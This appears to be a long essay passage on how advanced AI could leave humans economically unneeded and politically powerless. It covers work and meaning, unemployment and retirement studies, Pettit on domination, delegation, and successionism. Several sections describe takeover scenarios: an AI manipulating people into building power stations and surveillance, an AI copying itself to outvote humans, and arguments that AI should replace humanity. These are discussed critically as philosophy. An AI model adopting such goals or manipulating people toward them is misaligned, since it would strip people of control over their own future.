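Few people, though, judge whether they would be missed by their effect on the whole economy. If a nurse left her job today, the people on her ward would notice, even if the effect on the economy was negligible. The hospital could hire somebody else, but that would leave another ward or occupation short of staff. Her work therefore adds something even though she is replaceable. With abundant compute, the hospital could replace her with AI without causing a noticeable shortage elsewhere.

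*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that humans "will indeed be missed", because somebody has to decide what machines should aim for, check what they have done and take legal responsibility for it. On this view, growth depends more on the cost of human checking than on the cost of automation. This could be true for years, but AGI could also do the checking, so the disagreement is about whether AGI will arrive.

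People who lose their work can lose an income, the esteem of others, and the knowledge that their effort makes a difference. These do not always go together. An anonymous blood donor gets neither money nor praise, but she knows a patient will need the blood. A civil servant whose reports go unread has a salary and perhaps her neighbours' respect, but her effort achieves nothing. A government can replace lost income, and people can admire one another for things other than work, but neither would make the civil servant's reports useful.

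### Losing the job and losing the point

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if AI went well. Hammerton (2024), in a review with the same title, explains the book's distinction between two kinds of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do almost all paid work, but people still have good reasons to cook, garden and raise children. In "deep redundancy", machines also do these things better, so human effort has almost no practical use.

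Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by developing a culture of leisure, in which schools taught children to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation instead of preparing them for jobs. Rich countries have already moved some way towards this. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* reports that their average working week has fallen from over 60 hours in the late nineteenth century to under 40. But other people still rely on someone who works 35 hours a week.

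Deep redundancy would threaten leisure too. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* describes Bostrom's finding that many activities people value for their own sake turn out to serve largely practical ends. One way to test this is to imagine getting the result without the effort. If a pill protected the heart as well as running does, someone who runs for that reason would stop, but someone who likes the park at dawn would carry on. Calum Chace, another reviewer, lists shopping, gardening and looking for antiques among the pastimes that could come to feel pointless.

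Much of this depends on technology that nobody knows how to build. Bostrom says in Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that putting a skill directly into a brain could require reading and changing up to trillions of connections between its cells. People would therefore still have to learn in the ordinary way long after machines had taken their jobs. But friendship could become partly redundant much sooner. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), the host, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who would rather discuss her problems with an AI than with some of her other friends, though she doesn't yet prefer it to talking with him.

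Whether a life without useful effort could still be meaningful depends on what meaning requires. Bostrom considers the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that people must produce something of value, which they could not do under deep redundancy. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that people would have more opportunity to do so than they have now. He also thinks great pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure and beauty against meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the exchange would be worth it.

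People might also alter their brains so they don't mind being unneeded. Chace recalls Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, who has rewired himself to delight in carving chair legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but Bostrom thinks his life is boring. If Bostrom is right, a survey of how satisfied people felt would miss part of the loss.

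### Teaching one's own child

Suppose a father wants to teach his daughter fractions. She would need 25 hours to learn them from him, but only ten to learn them better from a machine tutor. If machines had taken only his job, he would have more time to teach her. But because the tutor also teaches better than he does, his lessons would take up 15 hours that she could have spent playing. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson quotes Bostrom's suggestion that you might one day be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting".

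The father might answer that he and his daughter enjoy the time together. That is a reason to spend time with her, but not to teach her fractions. The tutor could teach her those in ten hours, and her father could take her swimming in the other 15.

The father has a better reason to teach his daughter if she wants to learn from him. Bostrom told the Clearer Thinking podcast that people can give one another real purposes in this way. If A cares about B's wishes, and B wants A to do something personally, no machine can do it for A. The father's effort makes a difference again, because without it his daughter would not get what she wants. But if she only pretended to want lessons so that he would feel needed, he would be in the same position as the civil servant whose reports nobody reads.

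Bostrom admits that the example with A and B is a little contrived, but he thinks many traditions work similarly. If a family has always taught its children an old song, a robot that taught them the song would not be continuing the tradition. He also told Bi that something would be lost if a better robot replaced a parent, even if nobody noticed, because part of what people value is their connection to a particular person.

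Whether an AI tutor teaches a girl better than her father does depends on what counts as the result. If all that matters is how well she understands fractions, her father should leave it to the tutor. If it also matters that she learned them from him, the tutor cannot provide that. Most parents would probably want some of both, and would choose to teach things where a slow or clumsy lesson does little harm, such as how to make a grandmother's dumplings.

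People would still have reason to learn if machines became better teachers. In a column for Prospect, the philosopher Sasha Mudd argues that people rightly value learning apart from what it lets them produce, because it teaches them to think for themselves, tolerate frustration and question their own prejudices. The daughter could gain all this from a machine tutor if it made her do the work. Her father could gain it too by studying something himself.

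### Achievement and chosen difficulty

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation can take away people's achievements at work even when they keep their jobs. They call this an "achievement gap". They judge an achievement by four things: how valuable the result is, how far the person, rather than luck, produced it, how much time and effort they put in, and how freely they did so.

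A literary translator who used to choose every word may now correct a machine's draft. The novel may read just as well, but she has contributed less to it and put in less effort. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by software may be as tired as ever, but he no longer does the planning. Danaher and Nyholm think designers and supervisors keep more of the credit, though even they lose some when a system finds solutions they neither foresaw nor understand.

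*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a reply to Danaher and Nyholm, agrees that automation may make work less meaningful but finds the idea of an achievement gap ambiguous and much less worrying. One ambiguity is whether the gap means a loss for particular workers or less achievement overall. The translator's loss does not show that there is less achievement overall, because the same software might help a retired bus driver make the film he has always imagined. To show an overall loss, researchers would have to compare the achievements AI takes away with those it makes possible.

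Danaher had already proposed a remedy in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), where he argues that people without useful work could find achievement in games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A game in this sense has three parts:

1. a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a ball into a hole;
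2. rules that forbid the easiest ways of reaching it, such as carrying the ball there;
3. players who accept those rules because they want the activity that the rules make possible.

A machine that could put the ball in the hole every time would not spoil golf, because golfers already choose not to use easier methods. The same is true of climbing mountains and learning to juggle. Bostrom calls goals like these "artificial purpose".

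A game can meet three of Danaher and Nyholm's four standards, since it can demand great skill and commitment, and people usually play it freely. It falls short only on the value of the result, because nobody needs a golf ball to be in a hole. Games could therefore replace the achievement people get from work, but not the knowledge that they have helped someone else. A surgeon who took up golf might be as proud of a good round as of a good operation, even though the round wouldn't help a patient.

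### What chess can show

Chess is a good test case because machines have been better at it than people for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. People still play it, and the website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022, though not all of them are active. Far more spectators follow matches between people than matches between programs, even though the programs play better.

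Organisers have had to protect the human game by banning players from consulting computers and by looking for cheats. Other pursuits would need similar rules, and some would be hard to police. The judges of a poetry competition, for example, cannot easily tell whether an entrant wrote her own poem.

Some players do feel the loss. Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go, lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Lee had wanted to be the best, so he could not ignore computers the way a club player who wants to beat her brother can.

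Chess is also an unusually favourable case. Nobody ever needed the moves for anything outside the game, so players lost no practical purpose when machines found better ones. Hand weaving is a closer comparison, since it once clothed people and is now mostly a hobby or a luxury trade. Modern weavers may enjoy it more than their predecessors did, but they don't have the satisfaction of making cloth their neighbours need.

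Most people would also find it hard to get as much esteem from games as they now get from work. A plumber can earn the gratitude of every household she visits without being the best in town, but a chess player earns admiration mainly by beating others. If 1,000 people competed in one game, perhaps ten would become well known. Splitting into 100 clubs with different games would give more of them a chance to stand out, but fewer people would be watching each club.

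### An unemployed village

The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on one textile factory. The factory closed in stages in 1929 and 1930. In the winter of 1931–32, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team that studied the village's 478 families, about three-quarters of which had nobody in regular work. The researchers visited homes, asked people how they spent their days, examined library records and secretly timed people walking down the main street.

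The men had far more time to read, but library loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. More than half of the men the researchers timed walked at about two miles an hour, compared with fewer than a quarter of the women. Jahoda and her colleagues explained that the women had lost their pay but still had work to do running their homes.

The team also judged the mood of 100 families and compared their incomes. Incomes here are monthly, per adult, with children counting as part of an adult:

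| Mood | Families | Income in schillings |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | 16 | 34 |
| Resigned | 48 | 30 |
| In despair | 11 | 25 |
| Apathetic | 25 | 19 |

The unbroken families had almost twice as much money as the apathetic ones, so poverty may explain much of the misery. Jahoda later argued that a job also gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. The study could not separate the effects of losing these from the effect of losing the wage.

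*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) tested whether work benefits people apart from the pay. In the experiment, 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh were randomly divided into three groups. One received a simple paid job, another received the same money without working, and a third received neither. The job improved mental well-being much more than the money alone, and 66 per cent of those who had it were willing to continue for a time without pay. The refugees had little else to do, so work may have meant more to them than it would to people with other ways to spend their time. The experiment also couldn't show whether they valued being useful or just having something to do.

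### Why retirement is different

Most retired people do not live like the men of Marienthal, though they have no job either. *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being* (Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein, 2012) used a German survey that questions the same people every year. It found that people who retired by choice were about as satisfied with life as before. They liked the free time and disliked the lower income. People forced to retire by their employer or by illness became less satisfied.

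Retirement may raise men's risk of death. In *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018), Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found that deaths among American men rise by about 2 per cent just after they turn 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working. The study found no clear rise among women.

Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) came closest to isolating what makes unemployment worse. In *Changing Identity*, they used the same German survey to follow people into retirement. Those who went straight from a job reported little change in satisfaction, but those who had been unemployed became happier when they retired. Their days had changed very little, but nobody, including themselves, expected them to look for a job any more.

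Their relief suggests that unemployment hurts partly because people feel they are failing to do what others expect of them. Being called retired instead of unemployed restored some of the esteem they had lost, even though retiring had not made them more useful. Retirement also tends to be easier because people can plan for it, their friends retire at about the same age, and a pension does not run out after a few months as unemployment benefits did in Marienthal.

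### What people do with a guaranteed income

In one of the largest American cash trials, Eva Vivalt and colleagues tested what people do when they depend less on a wage (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). They gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, helped fund the trial.

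People who received the larger payment worked between one and two hours a week less than the comparison group, and spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else. They felt less stressed in the first year, but by the second their mental health was no better than the comparison group's. The money did not make most people give up work, but $12,000 a year is not enough to live on and they knew the payments would stop, so they had good reason to keep their jobs.

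### Unneeded people in a society that needs people

In all these cases, most people in the surrounding society still had jobs. An unemployed man in Marienthal could compare himself with Austrians who were working, and with the worker he used to be. If nobody had a job, there would be less reason for shame. Andrew Clark (2003), in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, found that unemployed people in Britain, especially men, were less unhappy where unemployment was more common around them. But having unemployed neighbors is not enough when people are also poor, as Marienthal shows.

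The evidence from pensioners may be too hopeful. A retired nurse can look back on 40 years of patients, and taxpayers support her partly because they think she has earned it. Somebody born after machines had taken over the work would have no such career. Many pensioners are also still useful because other people work. If parents had no jobs, they could collect their children from school without a grandmother's help.

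## Whether the worry is coherent

If any of several objections succeeds, the forecasts could be accurate and still give people little to worry about. These objections start from a position like that of a woman born after machines had taken over the work. She would have food, a home and equal legal rights, and she would never have held the power that her great-grandparents are supposed to have lost, so she might wonder what earlier generations had been afraid of.

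### Worth and protection

The word "irrelevant" offends many people because it seems to imply that they matter only while they are useful. Immanuel Kant gave the classic reason for rejecting that idea in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He wrote that if a thing has a price, something equivalent can replace it, but whatever is above all price has no equivalent and so has a dignity. A driver's labour has a price, and a machine that delivers parcels equally well can replace it, but the driver has a dignity because she can choose her own ends and hold herself to moral rules. On this view, people would remain irreplaceable even if AI did all their work.

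The Catholic Church reaches the same conclusion from different premises. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, warns that treating the two as nearly equivalent can lead to a "functionalist perspective", which values people for the work they can do. The note bases human worth on creation in the image of God, so on this view an unconscious patient has as much dignity as a surgeon.

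Pope Leo XIV then devoted an encyclical to AI. According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour. Leo XIII defended workers' right to form associations and insisted that wages be enough to support a frugal worker, rather than expecting dignity alone to protect them.

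David Hume described how people could deserve good treatment but have no way to secure it. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagined a species that lived among humans and could reason, but was so weak in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, he thought, but justice would not apply to them. They could have no rights or property, and "our permission" would be "the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". Annette Baier observes in *Hume on Resentment* that such creatures could still obey orders, give up what they had and resent their inferior position.

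Hume thought that justice exists because it is useful to people who have to live together and can hurt one another. He thought it would be useless if every good were as plentiful as air, because nobody would need to own anything. He also thought that people would owe kindness, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist them. Even if AI made many goods that plentiful, land and energy would still be limited, and people who depended on AI systems, or on the few who owned them, would be in much the same position as those creatures.

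He did not think that gentleness would always follow. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted the Europeans to abandon justice and even humanity. He contrasted this with the position of women, whom men were strong enough to keep in the same condition if they all acted together, but who could usually divide the men.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes a similar protection for people living under stronger AI systems that are greedy for what people make. If an AI took everything, its people would flee to a rival and leave it with nothing to take the next year, so it would take only part. People could also threaten to produce no more than they needed to survive. A patient AI would then do better to pay in advance for goods it could otherwise steal. Both protections work only if people make something the AI wants, because otherwise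 it would lose nothing when they left or went on strike.

The philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice is far more generous than Hume's, but it too starts from rough equality. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) quotes Rawls on the conditions that make fair cooperation necessary: people have roughly similar powers, nobody can dominate the rest, and others acting together can block anyone's plans. An AI that could copy itself and run indefinitely on electricity might have no such need to cooperate. The paper leaves open whether it would be people's equal in Rawls's sense.

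Someone who believes in dignity can reply that the weak have rights too, as babies do. But somebody stronger has to enforce those rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar remark that nobody really disputes that pigs are sentient, "but it doesn't do them much good". Compassion does achieve something. In 1822, for example, Parliament banned cruelty to cattle, although cattle could not demand it, but it did not ban killing them for beef. People who relied on compassion might likewise be safe only until their interests conflicted with something the powerful wanted badly.

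### Whether humanity ever steered

A sceptic can ask how AI could take away control that humanity never had. Nobody planned the spread of farming or the Industrial Revolution, and most people in history obeyed rulers they had not chosen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* concedes much of this. Humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no designed mechanism for steering itself. Its goals emerge from billions of people through markets, culture and competition between ideas. Even in a democracy, most voters could want a particular data centre switched off and fail to get their way, because its owner has legal rights.

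However, people can influence an outcome without planning it. Nobody designs the path that walkers wear across a park, but it goes where they want to go. If a café opened on the other side, they would wear a new path to it. The walkers have a great deal of influence by the test of whether outcomes would change if people wanted something different. People influence slang, fashion and the price of bread in the same way.

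Some unplanned outcomes do not respond to what people want. Drivers cause traffic jams that none of them wants, and fishing crews can empty a sea they all depend on. The sceptic is right about such cases, because people cannot lose an influence they never had. AI might help people gain that influence, for instance by arranging an agreement between the crews.

People have also sometimes shaped their future on purpose. Governments eradicated smallpox by 1980, and after signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987 they phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats the capacity to set such goals as central to control, and people would lose that capacity if they wanted only what AI systems had taught them to want.

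Medieval peasants had more influence than the sceptic's argument implies. An English villager in 1340 had no vote and might owe her lord several days' work a week. The Black Death then killed between a third and a half of the population, and the survivors demanded higher wages. Parliament capped pay in 1351, but many landowners who needed workers for the harvest ignored the cap, and serfdom had largely disappeared from England by 1500. Landowners in tsarist Russia also needed their serfs' labour, but the serfs gained much less from being needed.

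A citizen of an automated country might be healthier, richer and freer than that villager in almost every way. But she could not gain anything by withholding her work, even after a disaster. She would still have more influence than the villager did if she had a vote that officials respected, though she might have less if she lived under a dictator.

The objection does rule out any version of the worry that compares the future with an imaginary past in which humanity was in charge. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale on which 0 means no meaningful human agency and 1 means strong and effective influence, but note that a position on the scale does not show how influence is distributed among people. The citizens of a working democracy have more political influence to lose than the subjects of a king.

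AI can gain power without reducing people's power. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI systems could seize vast power is not enough to show that humans would be disempowered, which takes a separate argument. This is also true when AI gains power without seizing it. A woman who hires a good lawyer, for example, gives him power over her case and increases her own power over its result. A forecaster therefore has to name a particular influence people have, such as voters' ability to close a polluting factory, and explain how AI would remove it.

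### Well served and powerless

Welfarists think that only welfare is valuable in itself. If AI gave people longer and happier lives than any human government has, welfarists would see no reason for people to complain about having no power. They see power as a means to a good life, so people who have a good life without it do not need it.

The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on his master's continuing goodwill. *Just Freedom* (2014) opens with Nora from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in almost everything but who still has to keep him in a good mood.

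Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A family might get its income, medicine and heating from a company's AI system, with no court to appeal to if the company cuts them off. They could live very well and still take care never to criticise the company in public. On Pettit's view, they have already lost some of their freedom, even if the company never harms them.

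He holds that only agents can dominate people, so his account fits some forecasts better than others. A farmer who depends on the rain is vulnerable, but nobody dominates her. If people lost influence to a machine economy that no person or AI system controlled, they would be more like the farmer than like Nora.

A welfarist can reply that dependence is bad because the goodwill might end, and that this risk already counts as a loss of expected welfare. Two of Pettit's critics, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, make a similar point about freedom. They think another person's power reduces your freedom only to the extent that he is likely to use that power.

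An invented example shows how much the risk could matter. Suppose people would have 70 units of welfare a year if they governed themselves and 100 under AI rule. But under AI rule, there is a small chance each year that the AI stops caring about people, leaving them with no welfare from then on.

| | Expected total over 60 years | Expected total over 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 4,200 | 14,000 |
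| AI rule, 1 per cent yearly risk | about 4,480 | about 8,570 |
| AI rule, 2 per cent yearly risk | about 3,440 | about 4,810 |

At a risk of 1 per cent, AI rule is slightly better for somebody who thinks only of her own lifetime, and much worse for somebody who also counts her descendants. A welfarist could therefore have good reason to keep humans in power even if she doesn't value freedom for its own sake. The example is unfair to AI rule because it assumes that people who govern themselves never ruin their own country.

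Pettit and the welfarist disagree most clearly about an AI that could abandon people but certainly never will. The welfarist sees nothing wrong with this arrangement, whereas Pettit would still regard people as dominated. If engineers and courts could make it impossible for the AI to abandon people, he would have no objection either. Anyone who thinks a slave loses something even if his master is certain to stay kind has a reason to agree with Pettit.

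The welfarist also has to explain who decides what serves people well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give the example of one person who wants a nature reserve and another who wants a golf course just as strongly. Whoever chooses between them has to take a view about whose desire matters more, and other reasonable people will reject it. Rawls wanted the state to distribute things like rights, opportunities and income, which people can use for their own purposes, rather than measure how citizens feel. An AI that tried to make everyone as happy as possible would have to inspect people's feelings and weigh them against one another. If the residents voted on the golf course, they might choose badly, but they would have decided for themselves whose wishes counted.

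### Decisions given away

People could give up their influence without anybody forcing them to. A patient lets AI diagnose her because it makes fewer mistakes than her doctor, and a minister lets it write the budget because the last budget it wrote went well. Under an old legal principle, somebody who consents suffers no wrong. Stopping people from delegating would also take away some of their freedom. The Vatican does not object to all delegation either. Its document *Antiqua et nova* holds that people who use AI and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated.

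People's consent counts for less if someone manipulated them into giving it. Stock imagines an AI that wants more power stations, chip factories and surveillance, and persuades people that building them is their own idea. He adds that people are already building all of these. But they do most of it because they expect to benefit, and often they are right, so manipulation can't be the only thing wrong with handing over control.

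A more important question is whether people can take back the decisions they hand to AI. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit describes someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she refuses him a drink tonight, she interferes with his choice, but on terms that he set and can change. If he had given her the key for good, she would be in charge of his drinking. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it. The same objection would apply to handing every decision to AI permanently.

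People could also lose the ability to take decisions back from machines without ever agreeing to give it up. Suppose a country has 3,000 surgeons, whose careers last 30 years, and stops training new ones because patients prefer machines. After 15 years it has about 1,500 surgeons left, and after 30 it has none. The law might still entitle every patient to a human surgeon, but nobody could perform the operation or teach others how. In Sahoo's simulation, people similarly lose the ability to question AI decisions, through disuse.

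Stock describes an extreme case of this dependence, in which people let AI run their factories, vehicles and power grids for a century, and then the AI turns itself off. By then nobody can live without it, even though everyone had the right to stop using it.

People need not do everything themselves. In the example, the country could let machines perform nine operations in ten and keep 300 surgeons in practice, with a school to train their successors. That would cost money, and more patients might die if the surgeons were worse than the machines. But if the last surgeon disappeared, patients who wanted a human would lose that option without having consented to it. Keeping the surgeons would take a collective decision, because each patient gains by choosing the machine and has little reason to accept the expense and risk of keeping them.

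People who inherit the arrangement have not consented to it. Thomas Jefferson raised this problem in a letter to James Madison in 1789. He used mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that laws and public debts should expire after that. People now live longer. If everyone is an adult for 60 years and ages are evenly spread, newcomers make up half the adult population after 30 years and all of it after 60, when even a unanimous decision to give AI command of the army would bind only people who had never voted on it.

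But every generation inherits things it did not choose and cannot undo, such as extinct languages and cities built on flood plains. Lack of consent alone therefore cannot make an inheritance unjust. People who inherit a badly placed city can still build a flood barrier or move. If they inherited a government that nobody could overrule, they would also lack the means to deal with the other problems their ancestors left them. If that government served them well, whether they had a complaint would again depend on whether Pettit or the welfarist was right.

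### Better minds

Successionists think it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Moravec called intelligent machines "mind children" because they would inherit human culture, though not human genes. In *Mind Children*, he expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then, like elderly parents, to "silently fade away".

Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025:

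1. Humanity has no single view of what should happen and no government that could enforce one.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

These reasons could all be correct and succession could still be a disaster, since something inevitable can also be bad. Sutton gives a different reason for welcoming succession. He sees the arrival of designed minds as a major stage in the history of the universe, and suggests that people can choose to think of AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them.

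Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI market research firm Emerj, uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. He thinks it would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers. Because intelligence alone would not be enough, he wants people to agree on what would make a successor worthy before anybody builds one.

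The argument for succession is strongest if people matter because of abilities such as feeling, reasoning and creating, and if AI could have more of them. A future that belonged to AI might then contain more of everything valuable, and people who opposed it would have to prefer their own species simply because it is theirs.

Bernard Williams defended that preference in his posthumous 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that things would go better without human beings. If people started agreeing with them, he thought, the right question to ask would be "Which side are you on?" He argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans have or lack importance. People can judge only by the values they hold as human beings, so they make no mistake about the universe when they care specially about one another.

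Williams denied that favouring humans is like racism. Racists usually feel obliged to offer some further reason, such as a supposed lack of intelligence, which evidence can refute. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason to help a stranger, and others accept it. Still, people have also used loyalty to their own side to excuse massacres, and Williams's argument does not show how far they may go in favouring humans. It is more convincing as a reason for people to refuse to be replaced than as an excuse for mistreating AI systems that could suffer.

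A successionist might also answer Williams's question by saying that AI systems are on the human side. They learn from human writing, so they would have more in common with people than his aliens had, and if Moravec is right, they are humanity's children. Even so, children usually take over as their parents die, and they are not entitled to displace parents who are still alive.

Better minds would not necessarily have greater rights. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use Rawls's account of a person as someone with the capacities for a sense of justice and for pursuing an idea of the good life. Everyone with both capacities counts as a full and equal member of society, so a genius has no more right to a home than her neighbour. An AI with both would join the existing members without displacing them. Rawls also objected that adding up welfare across different lives ignores the distinction between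 persons. Starving one person to make room for a happier one would be an extreme example.

This argument concerns harm to people who already exist. It is weaker if humanity ends because people freely choose to have fewer children, which is one way to read Moravec's "fade away". In that case, nobody would have starved or lost a home. Anyone who still saw this as a loss would have to value the survival of humanity itself, as Williams's argument allows.

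The largest doubt is whether AI systems would experience anything. If they did not, a civilisation made up only of them would have nobody to enjoy its achievements. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared this to "a Disneyland without children". In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues checked AI systems against several scientific theories of consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. *Antiqua et nova* is more sceptical, and emphasises that AI lacks a body and the experiences that shape a human life.

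Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an AI could be a person without feeling anything, because neither of Rawls's two powers requires sentience and people can recognise both from behaviour. They do not believe current systems have these powers, and they doubt future ones will acquire them unless somebody designs them to. Even if they are right, an AI's claim to be a citizen would not answer Bostrom, because it would show that people owed the AI fair treatment but not that a world without any feeling would be good.

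Even by their own reasoning, successionists who care about happiness would do better to wait until researchers have settled whether AI systems have experiences, provided that the question has an answer and the delay does not lose too much value. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems have experiences, and that if they do, their civilisation would be worth 20 times as much as a human one. Replacing people now would have an expected value of 2 (0.1 × 20), compared with 1 for keeping them, so a successionist might want to take the gamble. Waiting for the answer, and handing over only if it is yes, would raise the expected value to 2.9 (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1), minus whatever value is lost through the delay.

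AI could also take over because people tried to treat it fairly. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask how many votes an AI person should have if it can copy itself and merge with its copies. In a country of 50 million human voters, an AI that ran 60 million copies of itself could win every election if each copy had a vote. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar therefore reject extending human rights to artificial persons on the same terms. They want philosophers to work out what each kind of person would owe the other before anyone builds an AI that qualifies as a person.
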